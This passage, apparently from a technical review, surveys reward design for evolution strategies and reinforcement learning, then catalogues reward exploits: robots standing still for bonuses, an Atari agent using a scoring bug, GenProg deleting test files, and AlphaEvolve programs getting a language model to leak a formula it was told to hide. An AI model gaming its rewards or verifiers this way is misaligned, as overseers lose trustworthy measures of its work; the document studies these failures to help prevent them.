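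Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between their score and what people wanted. They used speed as their humanoid's fitness score. In a separate experiment, a person described how its running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. When 20 people compared videos of the two results, a large majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, which ran more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait. *REvolve* (2024), which also evolves reward functions with GPT-4, calculates its fitness scores from human feedback. Human feedback can capture qualities that are hard to measure, but the search then depends on what people notice.

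An outer score can also contain a simple error. The Eureka paper's task list includes DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward, which are both described as closing an open door. But one counts as a success when the door-handle distance is above 0.5, and the other when it is below 0.5. This may only be a misprint. If the program used both tests, the search would have improved a reward for the wrong result on one of the tasks, and the error would not have been visible in the scores.

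### Selecting for conditions the learner never saw

Animals' tastes evolved in particular surroundings, so a strong liking for sugar that helps an animal when sugar is scarce may harm it when sugar is plentiful. An evolved reward can fail in the same way if the designer uses the policy in conditions that the outer score never covered.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents GERS, a method whose outer loop evaluates policies in environments the learner did not train in. It is for cases where a developer can observe training in full but gets only a score from other environments, for example because a client keeps its network private. The learner trains in one simulated environment, and the outer loop tests the resulting policy in 25 others, where properties such as the robot's mass and the floor's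 friction range from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values.

The learner's reward is the standard one plus a weighted sum of the robot's measurements and actions:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ⟨ν, φ(s, a)⟩.

Here φ(s, a) lists the measurements and actions, and ν holds their weights. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns how widely to vary each weight, generates 60 sets of weights per generation. PPO trains a policy with each set, and the set's fitness is the policy's average total standard reward across the 25 test environments. The policy trained with the fittest set becomes the starting point for all 60 policies in the next generation. This added reward is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. Usaratniwart and colleagues intend this change, because the best policy for the training environment may do badly elsewhere.

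The final policies were tested in 100 new environments from the same range. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five runs. Domain randomization, the comparison method, trains directly on all 26 environments, including the 25 that GERS can only query for a score.

| Task | PPO in one environment | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
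| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but this is weak evidence about the method because no result could have passed the corrected threshold of 0.00625. With five runs on each side, the lowest p-value a two-sided rank test can give is 0.0079. The comparison of GERS with PPO reached that value on the pendulum and Hopper tasks, where every GERS run beat every PPO run.

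A more serious problem is that the evolved rewards may not have caused the improvement. GERS trains 60 policies per generation and keeps the one that does best in the 25 test environments. Even with an unchanged reward, some policies would by chance have coped better with a heavy robot or a slippery floor, and selection would have favoured them. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the search with the standard reward as a control.

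The policies were also tested with the two properties at values up to 4.5 times normal. They mostly still did well when only one property was outside the original range, but performance dropped sharply when both were. The outer loop had never tested such combinations.

The outer score was also the sum of rewards the robot received throughout the episode, so GERS does not test selection on a final result alone. Usaratniwart and colleagues say the value of GERS for rare or delayed rewards is still unknown.

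### When the outer score is noisy

Suppose one reward produces a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and another produces one that succeeds 50% of the time. If the outer loop tests each policy for ten episodes, it picks the worse one about a third of the time. With 100 episodes each, the error rate falls to about 8%.

Comparing many candidates also inflates the best score. If 60 policies all succeed 50% of the time and each is tested on 100 episodes, the best result will be about 62% on average. Carrying that score forward would make an ordinary policy look much better than it is. GERS avoids this by choosing its next starting point only from the current generation, even if an earlier policy scored higher. It also tests all candidates in a generation in the same environments and from the same starting positions, so that none gets an easier test.

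Testing a policy on more episodes gives a better estimate of how good the policy is, but not of how good the reward function used to train it is, because the policy may have done well through a lucky training run. This hardly matters if the designer only wants the policy, but it matters more in a search like Eureka's, where the result is a reward function for training new policies. Ma and colleagues trained one policy with each candidate reward during the search and five with each final reward.

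The length of training can also distort the comparison. GERS trains each candidate for only 81,920 steps, and Usaratniwart and colleagues found that this often ranked the rewards wrongly because the policies were still changing. They believe this is the main reason CMA-ES never settled on a set of weights. Longer training would take more computation, and they warn that it could also fit the policies too closely to the single training environment. A reward that looks good after a short run may also have a loophole that a policy exploits only after more training. If the designer trains for longer with the winning reward, the outer loop will not have tested the resulting policy.

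### The cost of two loops

ERL needs little extra computation because its learner runs alongside the population and reuses the experience that evolution has already collected. Khadka and Tumer report that it took only about 3% longer to run than DDPG. Evolving a reward takes far more computation because the outer loop has to train a policy to evaluate each reward.

| Method | Policies trained during the search | Cost |
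|---|---|---|
| AutoRL with SAC | up to 1,000 | up to 2 billion training steps |
| Eureka, per task | up to 400 | five searches, each taking under a day on eight A100 graphics processors |
| GERS | up to 6,000, each for a short time | about 490 million training steps, plus 30 million beforehand |

Parallel computing shortens the time a search takes but doesn't reduce the total amount of training. AutoRL trained 100 agents at a time, so 1,000 agents took about ten times as long as one. GERS saves many training steps by starting each candidate from an already trained policy. If each of the 6,000 candidates had needed its own 30 million steps, the search would have taken 180 billion. Even so, GERS used about ten times as many training steps as domain randomization, which used 50 million.

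Careful scoring also takes many environment steps. GERS tests each candidate over 100 episodes. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so testing a policy on that task takes 100,000 steps, more than the 81,920 used to train it.

A designer could instead spend the same computing power on evolving policies directly for the final result. ERL and MERL usually outperformed direct evolution when given equal amounts of experience. The studies of AutoRL, Eureka and GERS compared their evolved rewards with other ways of training a gradient learner, but not with direct evolution using the same computing power.

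## What direct comparisons show about learning speed

Whether evolution or a policy gradient learns faster depends on what a comparison holds equal. Milano and Nolfi describe a 2016 benchmark in which TRPO beat CMA-ES on 11 of 12 control tasks. Both methods had the same number of time steps, but TRPO uses more computation per step. When Salimans and colleagues gave OpenAI-ES and TRPO equal computation, the two did about equally well.

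Changing only the reward avoids this difficulty. If the same algorithm trains on the same task with and without an intermediate reward, any difference in learning speed larger than chance would explain comes from the reward.

### Walking with and without an upright bonus

Milano and Nolfi ran this test with OpenAI-ES, PPO, TD3 and SAC on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Bipedal Hardcore, a two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles. On each task, they trained each algorithm ten times with a reward for speed alone and ten times with the upright bonus added, then measured how far the best policy from each run travelled.

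| Algorithm | Hopper and Walker2d without the bonus | Hopper and Walker2d with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | walks | stands still |
| PPO | falls after a few steps | does better |
| TD3 | fails on Walker2d and in some Hopper runs | does better |
| SAC | walks in most runs | similar on average, with less variation between runs |

On Bipedal Hardcore, all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus, and all four travelled less far with it.

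Milano and Nolfi conclude that the bonus helps when an algorithm can't learn to walk without it, and otherwise does harm. This fits their results, but a designer can apply the rule only after training without the bonus. Milano and Nolfi give no significance tests for this experiment, although the difference between walking and standing still is obvious.

The algorithms also differed in ways that matter less when each is compared with itself. According to the appendix of Milano and Nolfi's preprint, the ES policies had 64 internal neurons, while the PPO policies for Hopper and Walker2d had two layers of 256. The appendix gives the training budget for these two tasks as 2⁶ (64) steps, which must be a misprint because PPO collected 512 steps before each update. The intended figure is probably two million. The budget for Bipedal Hardcore was ten million steps.

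Standing still would also slow the search, because longer episodes use up more of the two-million-step budget. ES scored 40 variants per generation, each for one episode. If every variant falls at step 100, a generation uses 4,000 steps and the budget allows 500 generations, compared with only 50 if every variant stands for 1,000 steps.

### How the bonus reverses the order

PyBullet, the simulator used for Hopper and Walker2d, gives these robots a standard bonus of 1 point per step. Suppose one robot stands still for 1,000 steps. Another walks well but falls at step 200, after earning 300 points for progress. The table shows their fitness with different bonuses.

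| Bonus per step | Stands still | Walks, then falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 302 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

With a bonus of 1, selection favours the robot that has learned nothing about walking. In this example, the robots' ranking reverses once the bonus exceeds 0.375.

A population of motionless robots then has trouble moving again. A variant that tries to walk and falls at timestep 500 loses 500 points of bonus, so it needs more than 500 points of progress to beat its motionless parent. A clumsy first attempt is unlikely to earn that much.

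### Why PPO benefits from the same bonus

Milano and Nolfi think the difference between the algorithms probably comes from how random their policies are and how well they explore. PPO explores by adding noise to its actions. This noise has a standard deviation close to 1 at the start of training, compared with 0.01 for the slightly noisy policies they tested with ES.

A PPO policy therefore has to learn to walk while random movements keep knocking it off balance. At first it falls almost immediately, whichever actions it selects, and a small improvement in its gait adds hardly any distance. The bonus rewards it for falling a little later. An ES policy can learn to walk without first learning to recover from these disturbances. It can also hold one pose for a whole episode, which is much harder for a policy with strong action noise.

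Results on Atari games support part of this explanation. In Centipede and Breakout, ES moved the player to one position and kept it there. In Centipede, ES averaged 26,047 points and PPO 4,182. In Breakout, PPO learned to intercept the ball from different positions and averaged 350 points, while ES averaged 30. Milano and Nolfi argue that PPO's noise prevents it from learning such simple strategies, which helps in some games and hurts in others. Over 21 games, PPO did significantly better on eight and ES on six. One of the six was Venture, where rewards arrive long after the actions that earn them, and ES averaged 1,150 points to PPO's 68.

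Milano and Nolfi also added noise to the ES policies on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. A little noise helped on two of the tasks and made no significant difference on the third, while noise like PPO's made performance significantly worse on all three. This confirms that strong noise makes walking harder to learn, but they did not report results for noisy ES both with and without the bonus. If their explanation is right, ES with PPO's noise should fail to walk without the bonus and do better with it.

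Some of Milano and Nolfi's other results don't fit an explanation based on noise alone. TD3 benefited from the bonus even though its policy is deterministic. Agents trained with SAC, which uses a stochastic policy, usually walked without the bonus, and even PPO agents walked without it on Bipedal Hardcore. They take the TD3 and SAC results as evidence that the algorithms also differ in how well they explore, and they note that SAC rewards randomness in its own policy.

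Discounting may contribute too, although they do not discuss it. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common for PPO, the motionless robot's 1,000 points discount to about 100 at the start of the episode. If the other robot earns its 300 points of progress evenly over 200 steps, its discounted total is about 217. Discounting would therefore favor walking, while the undiscounted sum used by an evolution strategy (ES) would favor standing still. Giving ES a discounted fitness and changing nothing else could test this.

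### Rewards tuned for each algorithm

Two million steps is a short training run. With more training, ES might have stopped standing still, and PPO might have walked without the bonus. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2020) used 50 million steps. They trained OpenAI-ES and PPO ten times each on five PyBullet robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

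The standard PyBullet reward has six parts. The robot earns points for speed towards the destination and for staying upright. It loses points for using energy, applying large forces, bending joints to their limits and falling. The upright bonus is 2 points per step for Humanoid and 1 for the other robots.

With this reward, ES scored higher than PPO on every robot except Humanoid, but the robots trained with PPO walked much better. In most ES runs on the four robots other than Humanoid, the robot held a pose without moving. The ES Humanoid moved on the spot to delay falling. Judged by reward alone, ES would therefore have seemed the better method on four tasks where it had mostly failed.

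Pagliuca and colleagues then looked for rewards that worked for ES. They started by rewarding speed alone and added other reward terms only when the robots behaved badly.

| Robot | Reward that worked for ES |
|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d | speed only |
| HalfCheetah | speed, minus 0.1 for each joint at its limit |
| Ant | the HalfCheetah reward, plus a bonus of 0.01 per step and a small penalty for large forces |
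| Humanoid | the Ant reward with the bonus raised to 0.75, plus penalties for pushing joints past their limits and for facing away from the target |

With the HalfCheetah reward, some Ants slid forwards and fell, and others stood still. A bonus one hundredth of the standard size helped fix both problems. The Humanoid learned to push its joints past their limits and release them, which launched it into physically unrealistic jumps. It moved quickly and then fell. The penalty for pushing joints too far countered the jumps, and the larger bonus encouraged sturdier walking.

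ES therefore benefited from intermediate rewards on the harder robots when the rewards were a suitable size. The Humanoid's bonus of 0.75 is close to the standard bonus that left Hopper standing still, but standing is difficult for the Humanoid, so a bonus of that size can help it learn to balance.

When Pagliuca and colleagues trained PPO with the rewards they had tuned for ES, it did much worse on every robot except Humanoid. It never improved on Hopper or Walker2d, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it improved at first and then got worse. They found that PPO needed a bonus about as large as the standard one, both to start learning and to avoid the later decline.

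The two studies share authors and much of their method, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. But the longer runs make slow learning an unlikely explanation for the failures, because robots trained with ES stood still and those trained with PPO failed to walk even after 50 million steps. For these robots, the choice of reward often determined whether an algorithm learned the task at all.

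### Paying the bonus late

Another way to keep a large bonus is to give it only after a robot has survived for some time. *EvoTorch* (2023), which presents a Python library for evolutionary computation, does this for a simulated humanoid. The usual reward includes 5 points for every step the robot survives, and the paper cites two earlier reports that this harms exploration in evolutionary search. The replacement bonus is zero for the first 400 steps, then rises steadily to 10 points at step 700 and stays there.

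Under this schedule, a robot that falls at step 200 gets no bonus instead of 1,000 points, so early selection depends on the rest of the reward. The bonus is meant to matter only once robots have learned to walk and their episodes have grown longer.

However, the schedule does not remove the incentive to stand still. A robot that lasts 1,000 steps earns about 1,500 points while the bonus is rising and 3,000 afterwards, and this total of 4,500 is only a little less than the 5,000 it would get from the constant bonus. The method depends on it being hard for an untrained robot to stand for 400 steps. This is more plausible for a humanoid than for Hopper, because ES found a stable pose for Hopper in most runs.

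### Other intermediate rewards

In *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026) tested rewards with different added terms on a four-legged robot with eight hinges. They trained neural networks with CMA-ES and PPO, using about two million time steps and ten runs for each condition.

The first reward was speed alone. On this reward, PPO did about as well as CMA-ES. The second came from Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement learning tasks:

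R = Vₓ − 0.5‖S‖ − 0.0005‖F‖.

Here Vₓ is forward speed, and ‖S‖ and ‖F‖ are the sizes of the control signal and the contact forces. If all eight hinges receive half the maximum signal, ‖S‖ is √(8 × 0.25), or about 1.41. The robot then loses about 0.7 points per step and has to move faster than 0.7 metres per second to do better than sending no signal.

PPO scored lower than CMA-ES on this reward, even though the reward was designed for reinforcement learning. Among the neural networks, only the simplest ones, trained with CMA-ES, achieved meaningful scores. Godin-Dubois and colleagues explain that penalising large movements makes the first steps of learning much harder. PPO may have been further disadvantaged because its exploratory noise produces control signals that the reward penalises. Controllers built to produce rhythmic movement did better than the networks because they were almost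 certain to move.

The third reward gave up to 5/8 of a point per step for moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the other 3/8 for avoiding sideways and vertical movement and keeping the body at the right height. This reward also gives substantial credit for standing still, since a motionless robot at the right height would get about 38% of the maximum. PPO again scored lower than CMA-ES.

These results do not support a general rule that intermediate rewards help PPO and hurt evolutionary methods, but they do not contradict the findings on the upright bonus, because the added reward terms were different. The scores measure only the reward used in training, and in the 2020 study ES scored well on that measure while standing still.

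### When luck decides the score

Even a reward that describes the task correctly may guide selection poorly if the score depends too much on luck. Milano and Nolfi found this in Slime Volley, a simple computer volleyball game, where they trained each policy against a fixed opponent. PPO quickly learned to play well, but ES failed.

Each episode starts with a ball launched in a random direction at a random speed. Early in training, the score depends mostly on how often the ball goes towards the policy's own side and how hard it is to return.

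Suppose two policies each win 60% of points when the ball starts towards the opponent. When it starts towards their own side, policy A wins 20% and policy B wins 30%, so B is better. But suppose each is tested on six launches, and A gets five towards the opponent while B gets only one. A wins 3.2 points on average and B wins 2.1, so selection favours A. If each gets three launches in each direction, A wins 2.4 points on average and B wins 2.7.

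PPO handles differences in launch difficulty better than ES because it compares the reward with the reward predicted from the current state. A point lost after a difficult launch is close to the prediction, so it has little effect on the policy, while a point lost after an easy launch has a larger effect. The method depends on accurate predictions, and Milano and Nolfi think ES should have the advantage on tasks where rewards are hard to predict.

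They tested their explanation by following each random launch with its mirror image. This balanced the launches between the two sides without reducing the range of situations a policy faced. ES then solved the task.

The study also tested a modified version of OpenAI-ES, which makes its variants in mirrored pairs. Both members of a pair faced the same launches, so differences in luck no longer affected the comparison between them. This version worked significantly better than the original algorithm on the balanced version of the game.

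Testing every variant under the same conditions removes this noise, and researchers who fine-tune language models with ES can do this easily by giving all the variants the same questions. An intermediate reward for touching the ball would not have removed it, because an easy launch also makes the ball easier to touch.

### Step rewards for language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, a step reward gives credit for each line of reasoning. Researchers often call this process supervision.

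In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, using school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers and required less labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required either feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. A model can reach the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out, and an outcome reward gives this the same credit as a sound solution.

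*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. One model learned to score solutions from about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, and another learned only from final answers. Each model then chose the solution it scored highest from 1,860 solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step feedback.

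However, the experiment used the scores to choose between finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote them. It shows that step feedback can produce a better judge of solutions, but a policy may not learn faster from that feedback.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose outcome rewards for large-scale training. Its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1* describes using GRPO to train a model with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek had also tried step rewards and gave three reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether a step is correct is also hard. A learned model that judges steps is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources.

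DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of step rewards were too small to justify the extra computation. Its results show that outcome rewards can work very well when a pretrained model already solves some problems. They do not show how many fewer training examples the model might have needed with good step rewards.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step according to how much it changed a separate model's estimated chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Compared with an outcome reward model, these step rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. The rewards came from an automated estimate, which required extra computation but no human labels.

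Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the training data covers the relevant situations well enough, the data needed to learn from outcomes exceeds the data needed to learn from steps by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This rules out an exponential gap under their assumptions, but the difference can still matter in practice. If the factor equalled the number of steps, a 50-step solution would require 50 times as much data. They suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms used.

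### Step rewards in an evolution strategy

Setlur's group trained with methods that can assign credit to individual steps. The evolution strategies used on Countdown give each variant a single score for all its responses, so they can use step rewards only by adding them into that score. This difference between the methods matters a lot for rewards based on progress.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem. In one response, the first two steps raise the estimated chance to 70% and then 90%, but a mistake in the last step makes the answer wrong. The rewards for progress are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.9, which add up to −0.3. Another response goes wrong from the first step, and its chance falls to 10% and then to zero. Its rewards are −0.2 and −0.1, which also add up to −0.3.

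A policy gradient method can make the two good steps in the first response more likely, but an evolution strategy (ES) that adds up the rewards can't distinguish between the responses. The step rewards always add up to the final result minus the initial chance of success, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. If all variants answer the same questions, their initial chances are the same, so these step rewards have no effect on the ES update.

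Scoring whether each step is correct avoids the cancellation. If one failed response gets four of five steps right and another gets one, their average step scores are 0.8 and 0.2. ES can then favour the variant that produced the first response, even before any variant solves the problem. But ES still receives no information about which steps were wrong.

Rewarding each step also requires many more judgements. A simple program could check the final answers of the 6,000 responses in each Countdown update. If each response contained ten steps, a step reward would require 60,000 judgements, including difficult ones about abandoned attempts.

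## How each kind of reward gets exploited

Every judgement that goes into a reward can be wrong, and a search for high scores will find policies that benefit from the mistakes. An intermediate reward adds more judgements. Write a policy's score as

R = O + λB,

where O is the measured final result, B is the intermediate reward and λ is the weight the designer gives it. Let policy T do the task and policy H collect the bonus instead. Policy H gets the higher score when

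λ(B_H − B_T) > O_T − O_H,

that is, when the weighted extra bonus is larger than what H loses on the final result. The robots that stood still for their upright bonus met this condition.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for delivering a parcel and 1 point each time it passes a checkpoint. A robot that makes the delivery passes 10 checkpoints and scores 110. Another drives back and forth past one checkpoint until time runs out, passing it 400 times and scoring 400. The delivery scores higher only if a checkpoint is worth less than 100/390, or about 0.26 points. In episodes ten times as long, the second robot can pass the checkpoint 4,000 times, and the limit falls to about 0.025 points. A checkpoint reward that is small enough for short episodes can therefore be too large for longer ones. Rewarding each checkpoint only once would solve the problem here, because a robot that failed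 to deliver the parcel could then earn no more than the 10 points available along the route.

Length matters in the same way for language models. *Cliff* (2026) describes a training method that can give a wrong response credit for its reasoning up to the first mistake. If each token before the mistake earns λ times as much as a token in a correct response, a long response that goes wrong late could outscore a short correct one. This can't happen if λ is below L_cor/L_max, where L_cor is the length of a correct response and L_max is the maximum length. Correct responses were about 0.3 times the maximum length, so λ had to be below about 0.3. A model could also earn more by padding the part before its mistake. Ruling that out requires a much smaller λ, and the main experiments set λ to zero. A designer who wants to reward genuine partial reasoning has to rely on the judge to distinguish it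 from padding.

### Bonuses that pay for going round in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. Ng, Harada and Russell recount the case in their paper on potential-based shaping.

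On a circle 20 metres across, half of each lap brings the bicycle 20 metres closer to the goal, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, 50 laps earn as much progress reward as the whole trip, and every further lap adds more. Penalizing lost ground at the same rate would make the rewards for each lap sum to zero, as in potential-based shaping with γ = 1. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), which learns step by step, but an evolutionary method would have the same problem, because circling for long enough gives a higher total reward than riding to the goal.

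A similar loop appeared in an evolutionary search. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy to train networks with 1.7 million parameters to play eight Atari games, with the game's points as fitness. In Q*bert, the player completes a level by hopping across all the platforms of a pyramid while avoiding enemies. In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this.

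In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) instead attribute the loop to a bug that stopped the game from counting the lost life. In both accounts, the agent gains points each round at no net loss. The agent was playing well if the aim was simply to get a high score. But if the aim was to complete levels, points for killing enemies were an intermediate reward, and a score that counted only completed levels would not have rewarded the loop.

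Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw other agents pursue large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies appear, and collected points for eliminating them. But it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out. They note that, unlike some reinforcement learning researchers, they did not clip rewards during training. Clipping limits the size of each reward, so it reduces the weight λ on the most valuable events.

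### Errors in the final result

Setting λ to zero stops a policy from profiting from the bonus, but O is still only a measurement. Let V be the result the designer actually wants, and let E be the error in measuring it, so that O = V + E. Policy H now beats policy T when

λ(B_H − B_T) + (E_H − E_T) > V_T − V_H.

Removing the intermediate reward removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

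Another of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Q*bert agents exploited an error of this kind. It completed the first level and then jumped around apparently at random. For an unknown reason, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent gained close to a million points before the time limit, so its final score no longer measured how well it played. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous record was around 24,000, and that the developers of another version of the game did not know about the bug.

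The exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the final policy in 30 games with different starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of them. Its average was still 263,242, which is consistent with eight games of just under a million points each. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A designer who looked only at average scores would have judged the first run's player by far the best, even though its median score was ordinary.

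The stories Lehman and colleagues collected contain many more errors in final scores. Peter Krčah evolved the bodies and movements of simulated creatures that were supposed to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some evolved into a long pole with a heavy head. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before, and Krčah discovered the reason only by watching them.

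Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994 when he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. He fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before he started measuring. Neither Sims nor Krčah rewarded intermediate steps, so neither could have fixed the problem by removing a bonus.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as ordered. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and after that the tests gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors.

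Deleting the files did more damage than returning an empty list because it changed every program's score. When all the programs have perfect scores, selection cannot favor the ones that work, so a single variant can spoil the search even if it leaves no descendants.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. The collection shows that many different outcome scores have failed, but it can't show how often outcome scores fail or whether they fail more often than intermediate rewards.

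### How researchers repaired AlphaEvolve's verifiers

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, and a verifier scores the new versions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system sometimes exploited a loophole in a problem's setup instead of solving the problem. Their two examples of weak points are verifiers that only approximate a condition and cheap language models that give unreliable answers.

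A condition such as "this function is positive everywhere" covers infinitely many points, and a program can check only some of them. If the verifier checks 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero only between two of them will pass. Checking more points makes such dips harder to hide but doesn't rule them out.

Rounding errors can also make a verifier unreliable. Georgiev and colleagues compared two verifiers on a problem about where a function last changes sign: a fast one that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions. But a slower verifier scores fewer candidates in the same time.

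Georgiev and colleagues took similar care with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round the corners of a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the verifier removed every part of the shape that left the corridor. To get a result they could guarantee, they divided the path into very small movements and counted only the cells of the shape that stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84.

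Another experiment tested whether AlphaEvolve could write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point and 10 units each time it questioned a language model that had access to the function. Scoring one program took hundreds of questions, so Georgiev and colleagues had to use a very cheap model. They instructed it never to reveal the function, but certain questions led it to repeat the formula in its answer. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could get the model to reveal the formula.

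The guesses were correct, so a stricter check of the final answer would not have helped. The designers wanted the programs to work out the function from indirect evidence, but the score didn't measure whether they did. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the leak by limiting the model's answers to "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes". The programs then did better than programs that couldn't question a language model, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, and the results were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

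A verifier can also score every case it tests accurately and still leave part of the goal untested. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in each row and column of an n × n grid. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every n, but scored the method only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other sizes.

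Making a verifier stricter can conflict with giving the search enough guidance. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders rather than the more obvious count of how many touch. The distance-based score gives credit for near misses, and it made the search faster and more successful.

### How the size of the search matters

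The chance of finding a loophole can be calculated in the same way as the chance of a first success. If each variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a loophole, the chance that at least one of N variants does so is 1 − 0.9999^N.

| Variants per generation | Chance of a hit in one generation | Average generations until the first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 334 |
| 798 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 |

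Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 798 variants per generation, and recent work on language models often uses 30. As with first successes, a small population mostly delays the discovery of an exploit, because 334 generations of 30 also add up to about 10,000 variants.

A designer who searches less to avoid rare loopholes will therefore also miss equally rare solutions. The search is more likely to find whichever is more common first. If loopholes are ten times as common as solutions, it will find a loophole first about 91% of the time. Lehman and colleagues think that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result, which would make loopholes more common among random variants.

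AlphaEvolve tries many more candidates than programs, because in its usual mode each program is itself a search method that may try millions of candidates before returning its best one. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits the verifier, a program that tries a million of them will find about 100 exploits and may return one. The language model builds new programs from ones that have already scored well, so once a program returns an exploit, later ones can copy it.

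### Keeping the best variant or averaging

Whether an exploit spreads after a policy finds it depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. A genetic algorithm that carries its best policy over unchanged preserves the exploit and can make many mutated copies of that policy, so one lucky score may be enough for the exploit to take over the population. Testing the leading policies again, as Such and colleagues did, removes those that scored well only once by luck, but it probably wouldn't have removed the Q*bert policy. That policy exploited the bug in only about a quarter of its games, yet its average score was still far above that of a policy that didn't use the bug.

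An evolution strategy moves its parent only part of the way towards a successful variant. Chrabaszcz and colleagues averaged the best 50 of their 798 variants, giving more weight to higher-ranked ones, and their formula gives the top variant about 8% of the total weight. They also tested OpenAI-ES, which ranks and uses all 798 variants, so the top one gets about 0.25%. In three runs on Q*bert, OpenAI-ES averaged no more than 12,775 points, but three runs are too few to show that averaging over more variants prevented it from exploiting the bug.

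Qiu and colleagues' z-scores also limit how far a single variant that finds a loophole can move the parent. If the other variants all score nearly the same, its z-score is about √(N − 1), however many points the loophole is worth. The update moves the parent along that variant's perturbation by α√(N − 1)/N. With α = 0.0005 and σ = 0.001, the parent moves about 9% of the way to the variant when N is 30, and 0.5% of the way when N is 10,000. A larger population is more likely to include a variant that finds the loophole, but each such variant moves the parent less.

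Averaging doesn't protect against an exploit that many variants can use to different degrees. If each variant stands still for a slightly different time and earns a bonus for every time step, standing still for longer consistently scores higher, and averaging over more variants only makes that trend clearer.

### Flawed graders for language models

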